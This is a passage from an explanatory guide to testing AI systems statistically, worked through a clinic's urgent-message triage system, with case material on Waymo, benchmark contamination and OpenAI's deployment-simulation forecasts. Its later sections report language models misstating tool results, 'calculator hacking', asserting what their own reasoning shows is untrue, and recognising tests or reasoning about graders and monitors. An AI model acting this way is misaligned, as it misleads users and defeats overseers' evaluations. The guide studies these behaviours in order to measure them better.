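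The comparison also needs a consistent judge of whether an attack succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both actually fail on half of the attacks, and an automated judge that is right 80% of the time on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, their measured attack success rates average 60% and 46%. The clinic should have doctors check a sample of the judge's decisions for each version separately.

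### When new failures become rare

After a while the testers will report fewer new failures each day, and the clinic will be tempted to stop testing. The decline shows that these testers are finding fewer failures with their present methods, which may be because few are left to find or because the testers are running out of ideas.

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 bug bounty programmes, in which organisations pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. Discoveries usually peaked within weeks of the launch and then declined, with a programme ten times as old yielding about 40% as many flaws a week. Each researcher could expect to find only a limited number of flaws, but the total found grew faster than the number of researchers. Part of the decline came from researchers leaving for newer programmes. The clinic should therefore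 bring in a few new testers before it stops testing. If they quickly find new kinds of failure, the earlier decline was mostly due to the old team's limits.

Testers can also estimate how much they have yet to discover. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) uses a method from ecologists, who estimate how many species they have yet to see from the number they have seen only once. The paper applies this method to fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to software. In tests on six programs, the estimates improved as the search went on, even though the search was biased towards promising inputs. However, the estimates concern what the fuzzing tool would find next, and users behave differently from the tool.

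*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the method to users. It divides the number of defects that occurred exactly once by the total number of encounters with defects. If nurses in a pilot ran into 400 failures, and eight kinds of failure occurred only once, the chance that the next failure would be of a new kind is about 2%. The estimate is too high on average, but it can be too low in a particular case. In one of the paper's simulations, with 25 encounters, it was too low in nearly half of the runs. The estimate also doesn't account for severity, so a harmless glitch counts the same as a missed stroke.

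The method doesn't work on a red team's list of findings. Such a list usually records each failure only once, so the estimate is 100% however thorough the search was.

### Known failures that should block release

Some failures should block release even if they are rare. Suppose testers find that the system never marks messages as urgent when patients describe the signs of a stroke in a certain informal way. The clinic receives about eight such messages a year out of roughly 8,400 urgent ones, so this failure adds only 0.1 percentage points to the miss rate, and the system could still meet its 1% limit. But it would miss all eight, whereas nurses miss about 3% of urgent messages, and late treatment of a stroke may cause permanent harm. The clinic should not release the system until the supplier has fixed the failure or ordinary software sends those messages straight to a nurse.

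The same applies to a serious failure that someone can cause at will, such as a message that makes the system disclose another patient's records. Its frequency in ordinary use may be zero until somebody discovers it, and after that it depends on the attacker. Feffer and colleagues count the disclosure of private information among risks unacceptable in any context. Sinha and colleagues write that many weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, and they recommend designs that are secure even if the model is not. For example, the clinic could give the system access only to the records of the patient who wrote the message.

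Kaur's rule for weighing a mistaken release against a needless delay leads to the same decision. If releasing an unsafe system would be a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, release is justified only if the odds that the system is unsafe are no higher than 1 to 100. A reproduced failure that the clinic has already called unacceptable puts the odds far above that.

All six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined revealed problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision against release. The developers may have been right to rely on fixes, but they often disclosed too little detail to tell. Feffer and colleagues also warn that conflicting interests may keep an internal team from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while outsiders who would recommend it often lack the power to block it. Before the search begins, the clinic should therefore write down which failures will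 block release and give the authority to enforce this to someone who does not report to the project's manager.

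## Estimating how often the system fails

A red team's findings can't show whether the system meets the clinic's 1% limit on missed urgent messages in ordinary use. To check this with 95% confidence, the clinic takes every message from a run of ordinary days, has two doctors decide which are urgent, and counts how many of those the system failed to mark. For now, we assume that those days resemble the days when the clinic will use the system.

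### A test with no misses

Suppose the system marks every urgent message in the test. If its true miss rate is p, it has a probability of 1 − p of marking any one urgent message, and of (1 − p)^n of marking n independent ones in a row. The upper confidence bound is the miss rate at which such a run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 messages, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. The bound therefore falls below 1% after about 300 messages without a miss. The exact minimum is 299, which the clinic collects in 15 days at 20 urgent English messages a day.

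Only 45 urgent messages in other languages arrive in those 15 days. If the system marks all of them too, the bound for that group is 6.4%, so the test can't rule out that the system does worse than the nurses, who miss 3%. Getting the bound below 1% would take 100 days of messages. Pooling the two groups would lower the bound to 0.9%, but the clinic set its limit for each group separately because an overall rate can hide a high rate in a small group. The bound is even higher for smaller groups. If 15 of the 45 messages are in Polish, the bound for Polish is 18%.

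"95% confidence" means that a system that misses 1% or more would pass this test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean a 95% probability that the system meets the limit, though people often read it that way. The probability that the clinic's own system is unfit also depends on what the clinic knew before the test.

The doctors have to read about 15,000 English messages to find 299 urgent ones. Reading only the messages that the nurses or the system had marked would save time but miss any urgent message that both had overlooked. Reading all 15,000 also gives a much more precise figure for false alarms. If the system wrongly marks 5% of the 14,700 non-urgent messages, the clinic knows that rate to within about 0.4 percentage points.

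### The risk of rejecting a good system

A system that misses 0.5% of urgent messages has half the miss rate the clinic allows. Its chance of catching all 299 urgent messages in the test is 0.995^299, or about 22%, so the clinic would reject it almost four times out of five. If it also had to catch all 299 urgent messages in a test in other languages, it would pass both tests only 5% of the time.

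A longer test that permits a few misses is less likely to fail a good system. Under each plan in this table, a system that misses 1% of cases has at most about a 5% chance of passing.

| Misses permitted | Urgent messages in the test | Days of English messages | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 15 | 22% | 55% |
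| 1 | 473 | 24 | 32% | 76% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 53 | 57% | 98% |
| 12 | 1,950 | 98 | 81% | Over 99% |

Using stored messages would spare the clinic the wait, but the doctors would still have to read almost 98,000 of them for the longest test. Whether the longest test is worth that much reading depends on how good the clinic expects the system to be. If earlier results suggest a miss rate near 0.2%, the system is nearly certain to pass the test that permits five misses, which takes about half as much reading.

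The clinic has to choose the plan before it sees any results. Suppose it starts with 299 messages, finds one miss, and extends the test to 473, hoping to find no more. Either plan alone would give a system with a 1% miss rate about a 5% chance of passing, but combining them raises that chance to nearly 8%.

### What weakens the bound

The formula applies only if each message is a separate piece of evidence. But one patient may write three times about the same chest pain, and a system that recognises the first message will probably recognise the other two. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of messages in each cluster and r is the correlation between results within a cluster. With three messages per patient and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 2. The 299 messages then count as about 150, and the bound rises to about 2%, twice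 the clinic's limit. The clinic can't estimate r from a test without misses, so it must either assume a value or keep only one message per patient.

Errors in grading can distort the estimate even more. Suppose the hospital that summarises discharge letters uses a second language model to grade the summaries, and one summary in a hundred is faulty. If the grader catches 90% of the faulty summaries and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones, it reports a failure rate of about 2.9% (0.9% from faulty summaries and 2% from good ones). More than two thirds of the summaries it flags are fine.

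If the hospital knows the grader's error rates, it can correct the result by subtracting 2 percentage points and dividing by 0.88, the difference between the rates at which the grader flags bad and good summaries. This gives the true failure rate of 1%. However, if the grader wrongly flags 2.5% of good summaries instead of 2%, the same result corresponds to a true failure rate of only 0.4%, less than half the estimate. It is safer to have doctors check every flagged summary and a random sample of the others.

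With this grader, a test that permits no failures would also be useless, because even a perfect system would have only a 0.2% chance of getting through 299 summaries without a flag. A grader that raised no false flags but caught only 90% of failures would have a smaller effect, raising a 1% bound on the failure rate to 1.1%.

Doctors make grading errors too. If the clinic's doctors and its system both overlook an urgent message, the test doesn't count it as a miss. Such shared errors are most likely with the urgent messages that are hardest to recognise.

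Running the same messages repeatedly adds less evidence than it seems to. Thirty urgent messages run ten times each produce 300 results, but if the system treats a given message almost the same way every time, the sample is still close to 30 messages and the bound is about 9.5%. Repeats are useful for measuring how much the output varies, but they are misleading if the tester keeps only the best result. If a system misses 10% of urgent messages on each independent run, and the tester counts a message as caught when at least one of three runs catches it, the system appears to miss only 0.1%. It would still miss 10% in service, where it reads each message once.

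Suppliers may also try many versions and offer the best, which has the same effect as choosing the measure after the test. If twenty versions each miss 1% of urgent messages and their results are independent, the chance that at least one will handle 299 urgent messages without a miss is 64%. The clinic can choose a version using one set of messages and test only that version on a new set. Or it can test all twenty on 597 urgent messages, still allowing no misses, which keeps the chance that any of them will pass to about 5%.

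### Failures too rare to measure

To show that the system missed fewer than one urgent message in 10,000, the clinic would need about 30,000 urgent messages without a miss, or more than four years of English traffic. Some uses require far lower failure rates. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for more than a million years on average before its first failure. Even 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years on average to produce one failure, which is still too few for a reliable estimate.

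Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then looked for a way round this. Developers normally fix each bug they find, so the trend in failure rates might show how reliable the program had become without a full test of the final version. In an earlier experiment they cited, one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed six bugs. They extended that trend to the required level and calculated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. They also had to assume that the trend would continue that far, which nobody could check.

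*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why progress slows down. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so programmers remove them early. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing one improves the program less. In tests of one command and control system, the total running time at the 40th failure was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. By the 130th failure, the ratio had risen to 70. The paper also cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution.

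A repair can also introduce a new fault. According to Littlewood and Strigini, running the repaired program for a long time without a failure seems to be the only way to become confident that it hasn't. So if the clinic's supplier changes the system after the test, the 299 messages are evidence about the old version, and how far they apply to the new one depends on what the change could have affected.

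Software that receives few inputs in service may be an exception, because testers can feed it inputs much faster than they would normally arrive. Butler and Finelli calculate that if the software received one input a day in service and each test took a tenth of a second, their million years would shrink to 1.3 years. The clinic's system is somewhat similar, since a computer can process stored messages far faster than patients write them. But someone also has to decide whether each answer is right, and Butler and Finelli note that this often makes testing slower than real operation. At the clinic, testing can go only as fast as the doctors can read.

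### Combining several systems

Combining systems that are each only moderately reliable might also reduce the testing needed. The clinic could buy two systems and treat a message as urgent if either marks it as urgent. If each missed 1% of urgent messages and their misses were independent, the pair would miss one in 10,000, and the clinic would need only two tests of ordinary length to support the claim.

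The weak point is the assumption of independence. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program each processed a million test cases. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this can happen even if the programmers work entirely separately, because some inputs are harder than others. Both of the clinic's systems may miss a message that describes a stroke in unusual slang. The second system will probably still help, but the clinic can show how much only by testing the pair on enough messages to observe shared misses. If such misses are rare, the clinic will again need tens of thousands of urgent messages.

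*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level but recognises that showing ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surroundings so that nobody needs the software to be that reliable. They cite guidance for the British nuclear industry under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further safety had to come from separate mechanisms. At the clinic, the separate mechanism is a nurse who still reads the unmarked messages later the same day.

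### Using earlier evidence

The bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n) uses only the test results, but the clinic usually knows more than that. In a Bayesian calculation, the clinic assigns probabilities to different miss rates before the test, then updates them in proportion to how well each rate predicts the results. If it started by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, 299 messages without a miss would leave it 95% sure that the true rate was below 1%.

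This approach is most useful where messages are scarce. Suppose the clinic is confident about English but unsure about other languages. It uses results from other clinics to assign an 80% probability to a miss rate of 0.5% in those languages and a 20% probability to a rate of 5%. The system then misses none of the 45 messages, a result that has an 80% chance if the rate is 0.5% and a 10% chance if it is 5%. The probability that the rate is 5% therefore falls from 20% to 3%.

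The result depends on the clinic's starting figures. Starting at 50% instead of 20% would give a result of 11%. So would starting at 20% but taking the bad possibility to be a rate of 2%, which is hard to distinguish from 0.5% with 45 messages. Before the test, the clinic should therefore write down the earlier evidence and its reasons for the starting figures. It should also repeat the calculation with the figures a sceptic would choose.

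For very rare failures, the estimate depends almost entirely on what the observer believed before testing. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts with a certain kind of complete ignorance, and then sees a program run for t hours without failing, should give it a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing. An observer who wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, must already believe before testing that it is roughly a million.

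A supplier's track record rarely justifies a belief that strong. If all n of a supplier's past projects succeeded, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one a (n + 1)/(n + 2) probability of success, assuming no prior knowledge of the supplier's success rate. After ten successes, that is about 92% for the eleventh system, and only if it is similar to the others. A good record combined with a long test without failures justifies more confidence than either would alone, but Littlewood and Strigini expect the gain to be modest.

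### How many miles would be enough

Driverless cars have provided an unusually large trial of these calculations. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the US research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. Their benchmark was the accident rates of human drivers in the US in 2013.

| What the test should show with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) |
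|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, from a test without a single event | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| A rate below the human one, with an 80% chance of success if the cars are 20% better | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

The top row uses the same formula as the clinic's test, with miles in place of messages, so it has the same drawback. Cars twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death.

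A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not use test-driving alone to show before release that their cars were safe in terms of deaths and injuries. They called for other methods, such as simulation and pilot studies, and for regulation that changes as evidence comes in.

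*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates, including RAND's, use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from an exact formula. The 11 billion miles would involve about 99 deaths, enough for the approximation to work reasonably well. The objection matters more for cars that are much safer than human drivers, because fewer deaths may then be enough to settle the comparison.

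A different criticism is that the calculation ignores everything known about a car except the distance it has driven. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list by someone who co-wrote a later analysis of the RAND problem, argues that nobody would develop such a vehicle without taking precautions that justify some confidence beforehand. It argues that asking how much the driving adds to that confidence is more realistic. But it accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it.

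### Waymo's record

Waymo's driverless taxis have since driven about as many miles as the 275 million in the RAND report. Waymo's analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles in five US metropolitan areas through June 2026. Its cars were involved in 841 fewer crashes that caused injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82%.

Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death than human drivers, a reduction of 55 crashes. These figures imply about 58 such crashes for human drivers and 3 for Waymo. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. If the crashes were independent and the human figure were exact, the upper confidence bound on Waymo's rate would be about 13% of the human rate.

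The evidence about deaths alone is weaker. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance. Even with no deaths, the distance would be just short of the 275 million miles that RAND's simplest test requires. The national rate also includes rural roads and freeways, so it is a rough benchmark for city taxis. Waymo has passed the 161 million miles that the RAND table lists for injuries, and an 82% improvement takes far less driving to detect than a 20% improvement.

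An outside study supports the general result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in four cities. The institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars were involved in 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind that people would typically report to the police. The study itself, *Rise of the machines*, also found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often.

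The advantage varied widely between cities. According to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The institute attributes the Austin figure to a small sample, so it isn't evidence that the cars are worse there. Still, it means someone deciding about Austin could not have relied on the 68% figure alone.

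Kalra and Paddock were largely right about what testing could show before release. Driverless cars drove the 270 million miles on public roads, so most of this evidence came only after regulators had allowed them there. Pooling the miles also assumes that evidence about older software still applies to the current version.

### California's freeway restriction

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department cited two recent incidents in the San Francisco Bay Area. Three cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The department considered the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because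 they kept entering construction zones despite corrective measures.

Waymo replied that the incidents near the construction site involved no collisions or injuries, and it also paused freeway rides in its other markets. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had led Waymo to halt freeway rides in California. The order will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

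The restriction is consistent with the crash statistics. An average over 270 million miles can be excellent even if the cars handle one uncommon situation badly, because so few of the miles involve it. The comparison also may not have covered freeways properly, since an earlier version of Waymo's safety page used human crash rates for surface streets. A car that drives into a construction closure without hitting anything isn't counted as a crash, although it may have put workers in danger.

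The incidents don't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous on freeways than human drivers, who also drive into closures. If the cars are safer there overall, the ban may lead to more crashes while people drive those journeys instead. Estimating how often the cars fail at closures would require knowing how many they had handled correctly. Showing with 95% confidence that they enter fewer than one closure in a thousand would take about 3,000 independent encounters without an entry. Encounters aren't independent when cars running the same software reach the same closure, so three of them provide little more evidence than one.

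## Checking that test conditions resemble real use

The clinic's calculations so far assume that the messages in the test resemble the ones the system will handle. If they don't, testing more messages will only give the clinic a more precise figure for the wrong messages. The test may measure a different ability from the one the clinic needs, or contain a different mix of cases. The system may have been trained on the test's answers, those answers may be wrong, or the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

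### What a score measures

Suppose the supplier advertises a score of 97% on a "medical triage" benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule. The cases come from doctors' exams and give each patient's age, symptoms and history in medical terms. A real patient might write "felt odd since lunch and my arm's gone heavy". The score shows that the system can judge urgency once somebody has set out the facts, but not that it can find the facts in a message like this. For the clinic's purpose, the benchmark has low construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is said to measure.

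Weak construct validity is common. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31% of the articles compared results with a more realistic setting. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Second reviewers checked 46 of the articles and agreed only moderately with the first, so the percentages are approximate. The review left out tests that companies publish without peer review, including many that suppliers quote.

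*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks that come from psychology. Scores on different tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). The clinic could run each candidate system on the benchmark and on a few hundred of its own labelled messages. If the same systems lead on both, the benchmark is useful for shortlisting systems. If benchmark scores correlate more with general medical knowledge than with results on patients' messages, the benchmark is probably measuring knowledge. Comparing only three systems would prove little, though, because two unrelated tests would rank them in the same order one time in six.

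Bean and colleagues also recommend separately testing any skill that affects the score but isn't the target, such as giving answers in a fixed format. Whether errors in such a skill matter depends on the claim being tested. If a system recognises a stroke but writes "very urgent" where the clinic's software accepts only "urgent", a researcher studying medical judgement should discount the error, but the clinic should count it as a miss because the nurse would never see that the case was marked urgent.

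### The mix of cases

A test can measure the right ability but use a mix of cases that differs from real use. The operational profile is the mix of inputs and situations the system encounters in use, and how often each occurs. Suppose the clinic's system misses 4% of urgent messages about breathing and 0.5% of all other urgent messages. In summer, breathing problems make up 10% of urgent messages, so the overall miss rate is 0.85%, which is within the 1% limit. In a flu season they make up 40%, and the same system's miss rate rises to 1.9%, which is over the limit.

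To check for this, the clinic can sort its messages into groups, measure the miss rate in each group, and recalculate the overall miss rate using the proportions in last winter's records. In a summer test of 299 urgent messages, only about 30 concern breathing, which is too few to estimate that group's miss rate precisely. The clinic should therefore add breathing messages from last winter, then weight the group by its share in last winter's records when calculating the overall rate.

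It can also mix the test messages with last week's and see whether a simple program can learn to tell them apart. If the program succeeds much more than half the time on messages it hasn't seen before, the features it uses may show how the two sets differ, such as shorter messages or fewer spelling mistakes in one of them. If it fails, the sets may still differ in ways the program didn't measure.

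Mismatches often arise because testers use whatever material is at hand. Bean and colleagues found that at least 27% of the benchmarks they reviewed relied wholly or partly on such convenience samples. They give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam's writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how well a model would perform on problems with larger numbers.

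### Leaked answers and faulty answer keys

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard measure of how well AI models repair software. OpenAI published it in August 2024, with 500 problems from 12 public Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a bug report, and has to fix the bug. Hidden tests taken from the original programmers' fix then check the result. Three software experts had reviewed every problem. In February 2026, however, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same.

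One reason was faulty answer keys. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In one, the tests required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned, so correct repairs that used any other name failed. OpenAI had picked problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the flawed problems still make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, or 16%. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by a research group that runs the benchmark itself, had put the error rate at 5–10%.

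The other reason was contamination, meaning that test material was in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per problem, trying to draw out details they could only have remembered. All three reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the problem for at least some tasks. Gemini needed only a task's identification code to do so. This proves that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much it raised their scores.

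OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and within months withdrew that advice too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with human supervision judged 27% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken, and a separate panel of engineers judged 34% to be broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outsider's audit of the whole set, found 15–24% of cases unsolvable as written. The best models were passing 80% of the tasks, more than the share OpenAI considered sound, so they must have been passing some that it judged broken. Weak tests that accept incomplete repairs could explain some of these passes, and cheating could explain others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions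 from the projects' stored histories. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it cuts off network access and deletes the projects' later history.

The clinic can check for contamination by testing on messages that patients wrote after the supplier finished the version on offer. If the system does much worse on these than on older messages of the same kinds, it has probably learned from the older ones. If the clinic gives the supplier labelled messages, it could also mislabel a few on purpose. A system that later repeats those errors has memorised the labels.

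Doctors who haven't seen the original labels should check the answer key by reviewing every message the system got "wrong" and a random sample of those it got "right". OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified looked only at problems that a model often failed, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict but unlikely to find ones that were too lenient. If a test permits no misses, a perfect system can fail it because of one wrong label or one false flag from a grader.

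### Replaying real conversations

A developer with many users can avoid writing test cases altogether by reusing what people have asked an earlier model. OpenAI described such a method in June 2026, which it calls deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out five steps:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
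2. Remove everything after it, and have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each known kind, and use the share of replies it flags as the forecast for the candidate.
5. After release, run the same graders on the candidate's real conversations and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve models. It left out business customers, software that calls the model directly, and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts provide little evidence about those uses.

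For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools. They registered their forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the method and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The outcomes therefore couldn't have influenced the forecasts, but the final forecasts came too late to inform the release. For the earlier models, the researchers worked out the forecasts retrospectively.

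### How accurate the forecasts were

The typical forecast was close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be about 15 or 7. Some forecasts were much further off, as these examples for GPT-5.4 show.

| Misbehaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
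|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning indicates is untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The last row shows the largest error, a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new misbehaviour the researchers knew of in these releases. When they later replayed conversations with GPT-5.1, their automated search found it, so the method would have revealed it before release. But for GPT-5.4, the replay predicted that calculator hacking would become much rarer, when in fact it became three times as common.

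OpenAI emphasises a different result, about whether each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Across three changes of model, the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in just 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%). A set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, which OpenAI uses in its launch decisions, did so in 7 (54%). Only four of the cases involve GPT-5.4, where replay was right about all four and the difficult prompts about two. The two methods differed in five of the 13 cases. In three of those, all about extremism, the difficult prompts gave no prediction because neither model had failed on any of them.

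A baseline that assumed GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 was harder to beat. Replay's predictions were closer than this baseline's for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but no better overall on the measure that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance. Replay did better where rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, with closer predictions for 8 of those 11 kinds. People deciding on a release can't use that result directly, because they don't know beforehand which rates will change that much.

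The researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the users' messages were the same, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the test set-up. Differences in set-up accounted for most of the largest errors, and without them the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main difference was in the software they used to generate replies, which did not match ChatGPT's and which they have since corrected. This is one more reason for the clinic to test inside its own message software.

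### Models that recognise a test

Another advantage of replay is that the model sees few signs of a test. A model that behaves well only when it thinks somebody is checking could pass many tests and still misbehave with users. Williams and colleagues measured how much various conversations looked like tests to GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test, and used other monitors to search the reasoning the model writes before answering for signs that it suspected one. In the table, "alignment tests" check for conduct such as deception or cheating, and "ability tests" cover mathematics, programming and similar skills.

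| Share of conversations | Real use | Replay | Alignment tests | Ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls it a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | About 100% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning states that this is an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27% | 0% |
| Reasoning considers graders or oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

The first row measures whether the model can identify a test when asked, which it may not do unprompted. The clues it used were often obvious, such as exam-style questions. The other rows are more worrying for alignment tests, because the monitors also judged that the reasoning they measure often affected what the model did. Replay's rates were close to those in real use on all three measures, but slightly lower. A reply under the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests a reason. Models become suspicious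 when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, and this seems to happen more in real use than in a replay without simulated tools.

Test recognition still limits what tests of newer models can prove. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published on 3 September, has sections on reasoning about graders and on evading monitors. These are connected because if a model can hide its thoughts from a monitor, reasoning that never mentions a test is poor evidence that the model hasn't noticed one. Six days later, OpenAI expanded the card's account of its limitations, cautioning that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and that readers should consider that absence alongside the findings on test recognition and the limits of monitoring.

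A system that marks messages as urgent has less opportunity to behave differently when it detects a test than an agent working alone for hours, but the clinic can check for this with little effort. It could run a few hundred messages through the system three times, twice as patients sent them and once from an account named "Test Patient". The repeat run is needed because a language model's output can vary even when the input is the same. If the marks change more often with the account name than between the identical runs, the system is reacting to signs of a test, and the clinic should remove such signs before relying on any result.

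### What a replay leaves out

Past conversations contain only what people asked of the old model. If the new model can do something the old one couldn't, users will bring it new tasks that the replay won't include. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about sudden jumps in what a model can do. The way people use a model also changes without a new release. For many kinds of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within one release than between releases, although OpenAI was also adjusting its instructions to the models during that time. Sampling the most recent conversations should help.

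The people in a replay also can't react, because each replay ends after a single new reply. A real user who got a misleading answer might ask a different next question, or trust the model more the following day. OpenAI found no meaningful improvement in its estimates when it simulated several turns, but it describes those experiments as preliminary. Leaving out users' reactions could matter most for harms that build up slowly. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.4 would encourage unhealthy emotional dependence in 11 of every 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 32. OpenAI doesn't attribute this error to the missing turns, and most of its large errors had another cause.

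The clinic's case is easier because patients write their first message before the system does anything. Replaying last month's messages therefore reproduces most of what the system will face in its first week. But patients may later learn which words get a quick answer, and only a trial with nurses can show how they respond to the marks.

Agents are also hard to test realistically because they act on files, databases and websites, and giving an unreleased model access to real ones could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the tools, drawing on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. They gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A third model was then used to distinguish real sessions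 from simulated ones. It misidentified the simulation as the real session only 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is about what guessing would give.

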